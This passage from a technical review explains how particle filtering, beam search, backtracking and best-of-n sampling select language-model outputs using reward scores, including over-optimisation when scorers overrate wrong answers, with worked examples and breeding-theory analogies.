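Golowich and colleagues ask how many candidates a filter needs to come close to an ideal result. The ideal is a target distribution, in which each output has its probability under the language model multiplied by its reward and rescaled. For a problem with right and wrong answers, this is what would remain if the model answered forever and someone threw away every wrong answer. They measure the error as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the filter and the target assign to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their bound is

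error ≤ H × √(C × (D + 1) / N)

H is the number of steps and N is the number of candidates. C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the true chance of success. D measures the scorer's error as a chi-squared divergence from the truth, and is 0 for a perfect scorer.

For a solution of 20 steps with C = 2 and a perfect scorer, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 80,000 candidates. The number of candidates needed doubles if the scorer has D = 1, and quadruples if the solution is twice as long. With 32 candidates and a perfect scorer, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes filtering hard than for choosing a population size.

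The researchers varied the two quantities separately in a test where they could calculate the target exactly. A small Qwen model wrote short texts under one prompt, and the researchers used the filter to try to make them resemble texts written under another. Sampling error rose with the scorer's divergence, as the theorem predicts, and with a stand-in for C.

Even with a perfect scorer and C = 2, an ordinary particle filter needs at least on the order of √H candidates to make the error small, so some of the difficulty comes from the way the filter works. The reason is easiest to see with one candidate, whose rescaled weight is always 1. It survives every redraw whatever its score, so the filter returns an unfiltered sample. With several candidates, each one's survival depends partly on which others happen to be present.

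A simple change removes this interference. The modified filter picks a survivor at random, has the model write the next line, and accepts the result with a probability proportional to its new score divided by its old one. It repeats this until it has N accepted candidates. In evolutionary terms, this replaces soft selection with hard selection, because a candidate's chance of acceptance no longer depends on its competitors. The bound becomes H × √(D / N). With a perfect scorer, one candidate is enough. With 20 steps and a very good scorer (D = 0.0025), 100 candidates guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while the ordinary filter needs about 80,000. The modified filter does require extra generation, roughly two draws for every line kept when C is 2.

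No change to how the filter chooses candidates helps enough if the scorer is mediocre and the filter never looks ahead. Golowich and colleagues prove that any method that decides which candidates to keep without using scores from later steps needs more than log H / (4 log log H) candidates when the number of steps, H, is large enough. This holds even if every score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth. With fewer candidates, there are problems where the method almost never produces outputs that together make up half of the target distribution. The bound is only about 1.3 for a million steps, but it keeps growing as outputs get longer, so no fixed number of candidates is enough for every length.

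### When heavier pruning helps

Particle filtering did well with far fewer candidates than the theory requires. Golowich and colleagues ran 100 trials each of a 32-candidate filter and best-of-32 on every MATH500 problem, using a small Qwen model and a 7B process reward model. The filter was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and the AIME results were similar. Earlier comparisons had reported averages, which could have hidden many problems on which filtering lowered accuracy. Both methods used the same number of candidates, but filtering took more computing time because it also scores every step. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that early discarding is usually a mistake.

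A second experiment fits the theory even less well. For 10 of the problems, the researchers made the scorer's judgements sharper or blunter, then measured how far the scorer diverged from the truth and how accurate a randomly chosen final candidate was. Larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the error bound would suggest. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some right ones.

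This is a good trade for someone who needs one right answer. If a problem has two equally likely correct solution methods and a filter always ends with the first, the filter has a total variation error of 0.5 but an accuracy of 100%. The same gap appears over a long text in an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, where a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is right if it contains no c. The scorer detects every c but slightly overrates any text that ends in a. If it overrates such text by 10%, a search that samples each letter in proportion to the scores writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 letters, the search's output distribution has almost no overlap with the target distribution, but every string is still right.

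Heavy pruning is therefore reasonable when the scorer separates right from wrong well and the user wants one answer. It is less suitable for drawing a representative sample, or for tasks where the pruned methods are the valuable ones. Ten problems are too few to show how common each case is. The measure also favours pruning because it picks the final candidate at random, so each wrong candidate removed makes a right pick more likely. A good final scorer could have found a right answer in a mixed pool.

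### How often beam search drops every right path

Beam search discards partial solutions more abruptly than particle filtering. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) counted how often this discarding ends a search. They used two 7B models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. Their main scorer estimated each one's chance of reaching a correct answer. To find out which partial solutions could still succeed, they had the model finish each one 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any attempt gave the right answer.

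In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the beam contained at least one valid partial solution but later dropped them all. In the rest, the model failed to produce a valid continuation at some step. The standard for "valid" is low, because a partial solution that succeeds only 5% of the time passes the 16-attempt test more often than not.

The same researchers compared beam search with repeated sampling. For DeepSeekMath, the table shows the difference in the percentage of MATH problems with at least one correct finished solution. Positive numbers favour beam search. Of the two scorers, one estimates the chance of eventual success and the other checks whether the steps so far are correct.

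| Difficulty | Chance of success, 1 solution | Chance of success, 32 solutions | Correct steps, 1 solution | Correct steps, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With one finished solution, beam search was ahead at every difficulty level, most clearly on moderately difficult problems. With 32 solutions, it was behind at every level, and much further behind on hard problems than on easy ones. The deficits grew when the models were tested on a difficulty level missing from their training. With the first scorer, the deficit on level 4 grew from 19.3 to 25.8. Larger scorers or more training data might reduce these deficits, but the researchers tested neither.

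The comparison favours beam search in one way, because beam search generated eight continuations per step for each finished solution. But the comparison counts right answers anywhere in the pool, and a user who can't check answers has to pick one. *Large Language Monkeys* found that most of the gain from thousands of extra samples disappeared when one answer had to be picked this way. The deficits in the table therefore probably overstate the loss in final accuracy.

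Joo and Klabjan compared the final accuracy of beam search and best-of-n, using the same scorer to choose the answer for both. They tested two small models on four sets of mathematics problems with 16 or 64 candidates. Beam search kept a quarter of the candidates at each step. With 16 candidates, it beat best-of-n in one of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. With 64, it won four, tied one and lost three. Here the larger budget helped beam search, perhaps because it kept 16 partial solutions instead of 4. Many of the differences were small, and the two AIME sets had only 30 problems each.

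A scorer that is right on average can still lose the right path often. Joo and Klabjan explain that a search compares many scores and keeps the highest, so it favours candidates that the scorer happens to overrate. Suppose 1 of 16 partial solutions can succeed, and its true score is higher than the others' by one standard deviation of the scorer's random error. It ranks first only 26% of the time. A beam of four keeps it 61% of the time, because four overrated rivals must beat it instead of one. The risk is greatest at early steps, because scores are noisiest when the end is furthest away. The losses also compound, so a search that loses its last viable candidate 5% of the time at each step still has one after 20 steps only 36% of the time.

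Drawing more candidates adds right ones, but also wrong ones that the scorer overrates. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, when the number of candidate first steps was raised to 256, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the scorer kept a valid one only slightly more often, or even less often.

Instead of keeping the 8 top-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues drew survivors at random with weights proportional to exp(score/temperature). At a temperature of 10, the share of selection steps that kept a valid solution rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on problems from an unfamiliar level. For scores between 0 and 1, that temperature makes the draw almost uniform, so near-random selection was better than the scorer at keeping at least one valid solution. It would be a poor rule for a whole search, however, because it fills the other places with weak candidates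 and, over many steps, amounts to almost no selection.

The researchers also looked further ahead than the single step of entropic filtering by having the model finish each partial solution once and ranking the partial solutions by the scores of the completed texts. This kept a valid solution 1.7 points more often on MATH and 6.0 points more often on unfamiliar Level 4 problems. Giving the early score and the completed-text score equal weight lowered the MATH figure by 0.8 points, so the early score was making the ranking worse. However, finishing 64 solutions at every step uses as much compute as many rounds of best-of-64.

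### Backtracking

A search can make bad cuts reversible instead of preventing them. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps one partial answer and, at each step, either adds a line or deletes the last one. The weight for deleting is the current score. The weight for adding a given line is its probability under the language model times the score of the text with that line added. The chance of deleting is therefore the current score divided by the sum of the current score and the probability-weighted average score of the text after one more line.

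Suppose the opening 17 × 20 + 4 scores 0.7, but its continuations average 0.1 because the mistake has become obvious. The algorithm deletes the opening with probability 0.7/0.8, or 88%, and can then draw another. Deletions are not permanent, so the algorithm can always draw the sound opening, 17 × 25 − 17, again.

Backtracking lets a search use scores that arrive late. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a scorer that rates a text as if its last line were missing. A search that only chooses the next line of a single text gains nothing from such a scorer, because every option gets the same score. With backtracking, the search can still delete a bad line when its low score arrives one line later.

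Errors in the intermediate scores also no longer bias the result if the reward for a finished answer is exact. In the long run, the algorithm visits each finished answer in proportion to its probability in the target distribution, and the errors affect only how long this takes. In tests on generating balanced brackets with a trained scorer, a much simpler task than mathematics, the algorithm gave better combinations of accuracy and variety than methods that commit to each block of text.

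Backtracking is slower than particle filtering. With a perfect scorer, the average score of the next lines equals the current score, so the algorithm is as likely to go back as forward. It therefore takes on the order of H² moves to cover H lines, or around 400 for a 20-line solution, and it has to make them one after another. A particle filter needs only H rounds and can extend all its candidates at once. Golowich and colleagues proved that a certain particle filter can reproduce the backtracking walk, which might allow some of the work to run in parallel, but they don't know how often this would be efficient.

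### Rejuvenation

Particle filters can revise text using a rejuvenation move. After a redraw has produced several copies of one candidate, the model rewrites part of a copy. The filter then accepts or rejects the rewrite using Metropolis–Hastings, a more general form of the Metropolis rule for accepting worse states. In the simplest case, a rewrite with half the reward replaces the old text half the time. Over many moves, this restores variety without changing the filter's target distribution.

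Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, apply such moves only to duplicates with low rewards, and rewrite only their last few blocks of text. The model continues both the old and the new version several times, and the comparison between them includes the rewards of those continuations. A version in a valley can therefore win if its continuations do well. They also prove that weights that include the exact expected future reward predict the final weights with the smallest average squared error. Weights based only on the text so far can be far off when the future looks different from the past, as it does in a valley.

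With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 78.4% of MATH500. On HumanEval, it beat the strongest competing sampling methods by 9.1 to 15.3 points across three models. Those gains come from the whole system, which also uses rewards to guide the filter and sharpens the language model's probabilities, so they don't measure the value of rejuvenation alone.

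Rewriting the last few blocks can repair a recent mistake, but not an early one. If the filter dropped every copy of the correct opening, 17 × 25 − 17, ten blocks ago, every survivor will still have a wrong opening after the rewrite.

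## Best-of-n: strong selection in a single round

Beam search and particle filtering lose good answers by deleting unfinished text and continuing from what remains. Best-of-n selects once, from finished answers, so it can't converge prematurely however strongly it selects. It typically fails by over-optimisation, returning a bad answer that the reward model scores too highly when the pool also contains good ones.

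### Why one round can't converge prematurely

In best-of-n, the draws are independent, so the 200th output comes from the same probability distribution as the first, however the reward model scores the other 199. In a particle filter, a low score can make some later outputs less likely, because the next lines all continue from the partial outputs that survived selection.

The reward model also scores outputs only once they are complete, so an answer that looks bad halfway through can improve before it is scored. The reward model can still misjudge a finished answer.

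Finally, best-of-n doesn't generate new outputs from the one it selects. It discards all but one of its candidates, which is as severe a cut as any in beam search, but it does so after the model has finished writing. Because there are no later rounds, it doesn't need to keep a variety of candidates to build on, as a multi-round search does.

Best-of-n selects only once, so the best of the n draws is still in the pool when the system chooses. Adding draws cannot make the best answer in the pool worse, although it may lead the system to choose a worse answer.

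A pool can still look as if it had converged. If the model approaches a problem the same wrong way every time, 64 independent draws may contain 64 versions of one mistake. Selection didn't cause this similarity, so milder selection wouldn't fix it. The argument also covers only a single use of best-of-n. If developers train the model on the winners, the winners influence later outputs.

### One output in a hundred

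Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are right, 79% are wrong and score below every right answer, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score above every right answer. Best-of-n returns a right answer only if the pool contains at least one right answer and no high-scoring wrong answer, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

| n | Pool has a right answer | Pool has a fooling output | System returns a right answer |
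|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 4% | 57% |
| 16 | 97% | 15% | 83% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 92% | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 14 and then falls, while the average score of the returned output keeps rising. At n = 256, the pool contains on average about 51 right answers and only two or three fooling outputs, but the system nearly always returns a fooling output.

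This scorer would do very well on an ordinary test, where it would rank a random right answer higher than a random wrong one 98.75% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (*Whether or Where?*, 2026) point out that standard tests of reward models average over outputs that best-of-n almost never returns. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

### The winner's curse

The highest score in a best-of-n pool is high partly because the output is good and partly because the scorer happened to overrate it. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term from economics. In an auction where bidders have to estimate an item's value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much.

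In the earlier example, where the score's random error has the same standard deviation as true quality, best-of-16 improved quality by 1.25 standard deviations. The winner's score is 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the average, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

The winner's curse doesn't by itself make further selection harmful. In this case, raising n from 16 to 64 still increases the real gain, to 1.66 standard deviations. Quality falls only if errors account for a growing share of the score as scores rise, which depends on the tails of the error distribution.

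### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal one. Suppose 20% of answers are right, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0. Each answer's score is its quality plus an error drawn from a standard normal distribution. An answer with a score of 6 is either a right one with an error of 5 or a wrong one with an error of 6. An error of 5 is 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so the answer is almost certainly right. Higher scores are even stronger evidence that an answer is right.

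If the errors follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the smaller error is only 1.9 times as likely. The ratio falls to 1.2 at a score of 20 and 1.04 at 100, so a very high score is almost no evidence about whether the answer is right. The Laplace distribution lies in between. If its scale is 1, the ratio is 2.7 at every high score.

As n grows, accuracy approaches 100% with the normal errors and levels off at 40% with the Laplace errors. With the heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first, then falls back towards 20%, the accuracy of a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur for any bounded measure of quality, as long as the errors don't depend on quality.

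In their simulations with up to 512 draws, accuracy never fell when the errors were normal errors of this kind. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, accuracy fell at every correlation between score and quality they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tails are close to normal and accuracy was still rising at 512 draws, although by the theorem it must eventually fall. Rising accuracy up to one value of n is therefore no evidence about accuracy at larger values.

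Normally distributed errors can also cause problems if they vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. The very highest scores then belong mostly to bad outputs with large positive errors, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. One simulated scorer failed this way even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the fall begins. They assume that right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with right answers higher on average but wrong ones more variable. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

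n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the danger point is about 7 draws. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. Small changes in a scorer can therefore move the danger point by thousands of draws.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems with several reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so accuracy can fall when n is large. They also built a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. It fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the higher one as the right answers, and stops once n passes the estimated point where accuracy starts to fall. With a reward model that was often over-optimised, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer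 samples on the affected problems, but it didn't raise accuracy on the others.

Best-of-n is still safer than training a model against the same heavy-tailed score. It can multiply an output's probability by at most n, so a one-in-a-million output remains below 16 in a million at n = 16. Training with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no such limit. Raising that output's probability to 1% produces a divergence of only about 0.08 nats, far less than the 1.84 nats that best-of-16 produces, and the gain in score may be huge. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure.

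### Coverage and average quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the rise and fall of true quality widely known. In its set-up, which later researchers have copied, a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for true quality, and researchers train proxy reward models on its preferences. They can then compare the gold and proxy scores for every output.

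The same curve appears when true quality is measured by whether the answer is correct. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 responses to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. For all three language models tested, the selected response's score kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

Huang and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between two risks. With few draws, the pool may contain no good answer. With many, the reward model's errors decide the outcome. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality between 0 and 1, their limit on the shortfall from an ideal model is

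C/n + √n × ε

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. C measures coverage, or how far the language model's probabilities are from the ideal model's. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the language model, averaged over the ideal model's outputs. If 5% of the language model's outputs are right and the ideal model produces only those right answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 20.

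The second term grows because the average error can be small even when a few outputs are badly overrated. At n = 64, ε can be 0.1 while one output in 64 is overrated by 0.8.

For right-or-wrong tasks, a well-chosen n gives nearly the best guarantee possible. Tasks with graded quality are harder, because the best answers may be extremely rare under the actual model even when the average ratio C is modest. In such cases, with C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best n guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.13, while the best possible guarantee is about 0.045. These figures again leave out constants and logarithms.

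Huang and colleagues get the better guarantee from a rule they call inference-time pessimism. It sets a threshold and returns outputs with probabilities proportional to how far they score above it. For four complete outputs with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and a caution setting β of 0.1, the threshold is 0.45 and the probabilities are 62.5%, 37.5%, 0 and 0. With β = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.3 and the third output gets a probability of 12.5%. For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, because no single high-scoring output can receive all the probability.

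### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues ask at which n true quality starts to fall, and they call this n the hacking threshold. A small increase in n shifts probability from outputs ranked below the e^(−1/n) quantile to those above it. This cutoff is the 94th percentile at n = 16 and the 98th at n = 64. At the hacking threshold, the shift stops improving average true quality.

Their theorem that the curve has at most one turn for any bounded true quality is too strong. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and those above the 99.99th. Best-of-n then returns a good output 40% of the time at n = 1, 59% at n = 4, 1% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 50,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the curve turns no more often than average quality does as the score increases. Stopping at the first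 fall is right when average quality rises and then falls as the score increases.

Finding the threshold requires some measurements of true quality. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one graded response per prompt, plus a pool of ungraded ones to show how highly the graded response ranks. They can reweight the same grades to evaluate every n, because best-of-n changes an output's probability only through its rank. A cautious version picks the n whose improvement over a single draw has the highest lower confidence limit, and stays at n = 1 if no limit is above zero.

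An alternative to choosing a small n is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random with weights exp(λ × score). Setting λ to 0 ignores the score, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between proxy and true scores for the top few per cent. When they reversed it for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. In a second experiment with trained proxies, some matched the gold model so poorly that the best λ was zero.

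### Average quality or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success as win rate, the probability that the returned output is better than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. They also measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order, since developers usually train reward models on such comparisons. Doubling every score would change the squared error, but it wouldn't change this measure or which output best-of-n picks.

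Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method that only samples and scores outputs can guarantee a much better win rate. Too large an n still does harm, because the upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to n times the ordering error.

The papers' conclusions differ because Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare outputs whose quality is very different from the rest. Average quality reflects the size of that difference, while win rate counts every comparison equally, whatever the margin. A system that beats the ordinary output 99 times in 100 and causes a disaster the other time has a win rate of 99%. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chat assistant whose users choose between two replies, but a poor one when rare failures are severe. For right-or-wrong tasks the two measures are equivalent, and both papers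 find best-of-n close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't degrade as n grows. It draws n outputs and returns one at random from the top n/M, where M is fixed. With M = 10 and 1,000 draws, it picks at random from the best 100. Extra draws locate the top tenth more precisely without making selection stronger.

The example with 1% fooling outputs shows how the rules differ. Right answers score 1, ordinary wrong answers score 0, and fooling outputs score either 1.1 or 2. The table gives the share of right answers each rule returns when the pool is extremely large.

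| Rule | Fooling outputs score 1.1 | Fooling outputs score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 5 | 90% | 12% |
| Inference-time pessimism, β = 0.1 | 94% | 86% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 90% | 90% |

Soft best-of-n works well when the scorer exaggerates only slightly, but if fooling outputs score 2, no value of λ gets above about 53%. The random pick from the top tenth uses only ranks, so the size of the exaggeration doesn't affect it. Raising the score of fooling outputs from 1.1 to 2 increases the squared error from 0.012 to 0.04 but leaves the ordering error at 0.012. The random pick would lose its advantage if large differences in score reflected real differences in quality, because it treats everything in the top tenth alike.

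Sriraman and Block prove their results without running experiments. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where users can tune n, because the variant needs tuning too.

### How often it happens in practice

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n at n = 8,192 with inference-time pessimism, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

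| Task and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |

The reward model mattered far more than the rule. On GSM8K, replacing the weakest scorer with the strongest turned a loss of 5.6% into a gain of 13.1%, while changing the rule never moved the result by more than 6.5 points. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers picked its best β but left n at 8,192. On MMLU and MATH, the margins of error are around 4 to 6 points, so most differences between the rules there may be due to chance.

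Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 responses per prompt, 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of outputs was at least as good as the average output. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. When Eurus-RM-7B selected the outputs, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Selecting with three other reward models reduced accuracy from the second draw onwards, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can also make selection harmful.

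In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth was bad in a separate half of the data. Capping n for those six gained 9.2 points on average, but the gain averaged across all 65 was only 0.85 points. Over-optimisation at these budgets therefore looks uncommon but severe, so it is worth testing each reward model on each kind of task. But 32 responses are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one output in a thousand.

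The same researchers found that the format of the scorer's input can matter. With 256 answers per problem from MATH-500, accuracy showed no clear decline when a reward model called Tulu received both the question and the answer. When Tulu received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual conversation format caused no clear decline, so the change of format may have caused part of the drop.

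### When very large n is safe

Very large n is safe when an exact checker scores the answers, success is all or nothing, and the model has a reasonable chance of producing a success. The checker never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, and all passing answers are equally good, so choosing among them loses nothing. The only risk is that the pool contains no right answer. If each output is right with probability p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If one output in a thousand is right, about 4,600 draws give a 99% chance of success.

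Even when best-of-n keeps improving without an exact checker, it improves more slowly. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, the error rate falls roughly as a power of n, because more draws also bring more wrong answers that might outscore the right ones. If the error rate is proportional to 1/√n, for example, halving it takes four times as many draws.

Many checkers that seem exact accept some wrong outputs, such as a program that passes every test but is still wrong. If a share p of outputs is right, a share q is wrong but passes, and the system picks at random among those that pass, accuracy approaches p/(p + q) as n grows. If q is 1%, that limit is 95% when 20% of outputs are right and 9% when 0.1% are. Drawing more outputs doesn't reduce accuracy with such a checker, whereas it does with a graded score that ranks bad outputs highest. But on hard problems, most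 of the outputs the checker accepts will be wrong however large n is.

### Better judges and lost candidates

A better final judge can repair over-optimisation without generating any new text. In the example with 256 draws, a judge that recognised the fooling outputs would raise accuracy from 8% to almost 100% on the same pool. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports a more modest improvement from calibrating the weights of several combined reward models, which reduced over-optimisation while preserving performance on mathematics and questions about images. Combining judges helps most when they make different mistakes, because an output that all of them overrate is still selected.

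A better final judge can't restore a candidate that the search discarded early, such as the answer 408 in the beam search for 17 × 24. The system would have to start again, or resume from the sound opening if it had saved the openings it discarded.

Some remedies for one failure make the other worse. Widening a beam while drawing the same number of continuations gives a low-scoring opening a better chance to survive, but it also sends more candidates to the final judge, and one of them may fool it. In the example, cutting best-of-n from 256 draws to 14 avoids most outputs that fool the judge. But on a problem where one answer in 200 is right, 14 draws would include no right answer 93% of the time.

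## How strong selection should be, and how early

The best selection strength depends on how many rounds remain, how many candidates can be scored in each round, how accurate the scores are, and how rugged the fitness landscape is. On a rugged landscape, the value of one change often depends on the others. The number of rounds matters because strong selection in one round removes variety that later rounds could have built on. Animal breeders had a theory of this trade-off by 1960.

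### How far selection can go

Suppose a breeder measures 100 animals in each generation and breeds from the best few. With fewer parents, the first gain is larger but drift is stronger, so the herd loses more useful gene variants by chance. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated how far such a programme can get before it runs out of variation. As in the fixation formula, a variant's chance of taking over from a given starting frequency depends only on N × s, where s is the variant's advantage and N is the effective population size, the number of parents that would produce the same drift in an idealised population. Because s is proportional to the selection intensity i, the limit depends on N × i.

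When N × i is small, the total gain is 2N times the gain in the first generation. Each animal carries two copies of each gene, so drift removes 1/(2N) of the variation per generation, and the gains shrink at the same rate. As multiples of the first generation's gain, they add up to 1 + (1 − 1/(2N)) + (1 − 1/(2N))² + … = 2N.

Keeping half the animals gives the highest limit. If the breeder keeps a fraction p of T animals, N is pT. With normally distributed scores, the intensity i is φ(x)/p, where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off x. Multiplying the two cancels p, so N × i is T × φ(x). The curve is highest at the mean, and a cut-off there keeps half the animals. Keeping a quarter gives 80% of the maximum N × i, and keeping a tenth gives only 44%.

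The limit can take a long time to reach, though. The table applies Robertson's formula to the herd of 100. One unit is the first-generation gain from an intensity of 1.

| Parents kept | 1 generation | 5 generations | 20 generations | 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 21.1 | 55.1 | 63.6 |
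| 50 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 50.6 | 79.8 |

Keeping half overtakes keeping a quarter only after about 136 generations. Real programmes often stop much earlier. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* describes mice bred for longer shin bones from only 14 to 16 pairs per generation. Their bones were still lengthening after 17 generations, and the expected limit was around generation 90.

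The theory assumes that genes add up independently, that sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling them, and that no new mutations appear. Under these assumptions, Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, show that the limit depends on N × i × h divided by the square root of the effective number of genes, where h, the square root of heritability, is the accuracy of the score. In their example of a trait with 200 genes and a heritability of 0.36, 50 parents are enough for nearly all the useful variants to spread eventually. If h were half as large, 100 parents would be needed. A less accurate score doesn't change the best fraction to keep, but it causes a small population to lose more of the useful variants.

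Strong selection also reduces variation more than the table suggests. Robertson points out in *Inbreeding in artificial selection programmes* that the effective population can be smaller than the number of parents because families differ in the selected trait. The top scorers are then often relatives who carry the same variants.

On a fixed budget, more rounds also mean fewer candidates per round. Gorjanc, Gaynor and Hickey (2018), in *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs*, simulated 20 years of wheat breeding with one to six rounds of selection per year. When the breeder kept as few parents as possible, the final gain peaked at 12.8 standard deviations with two rounds per year. With six rounds, it fell almost to 5.7, the gain from a conventional programme. Keeping about four times as many parents raised the peak to 14.1 and moved it to three rounds per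 year. With a method that also penalised crosses between relatives, the gain kept rising as rounds were added, reaching 16.1 at six.

Part of the damage came from the statistical model the breeder used to select plants. The model predicted a plant's quality from its DNA, and it became less accurate as the plants diverged from those in its training data. A reward model can fail in the same way when a search moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on.

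### When the runner-up has better prospects

Robertson's theory is about using up existing variation. A language model also supplies new variation in every round, so each round requires choosing which candidates to develop further. Alpay and Desai (2024), in *Effects of selection stringency on the outcomes of directed evolution*, study this choice in directed evolution, where biologists mutate a protein, keep the best variants and repeat.

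The simplest model has two parents, one of which scores Δx higher than the other. The experimenter can make n mutants in total, and only the best one counts. Each mutant improves on its parent by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average improvement is 1/λ. The best of n mutants from one parent improves on it by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ on average. The i-th mutant therefore adds only 1/(λi) on average, and at some point a mutant of the other parent adds more.

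Suppose the leader's mutants gain 1 point on average and the runner-up is 1 point behind. The average gain of the runner-up's mutants is uncertain. It is equally likely to be 2 points or 0, so its expected value is 1 point, the same as the leader's. The table shows how much the next mutant adds to the expected best score if all the earlier ones came from the leader.

| Next mutant | From the leader | From the uncertain runner-up | From a runner-up certain to match the leader's prospects |
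|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

From the fourth mutant onwards, the uncertain runner-up is the better choice, but only because its prospects might be much better than the leader's. If its prospects were certain to be the same, it would never be worth trying.

Alpay and Desai make both parents' prospects uncertain by drawing each λ from an exponential distribution with parameter α. A larger α makes prospects more uneven, and the average improvements of the middle half of parents span a range of about 2.8α. Their plots compare strategies by the average logarithm of the best score, because a few parents have such good prospects that the plain average is infinite in this model.

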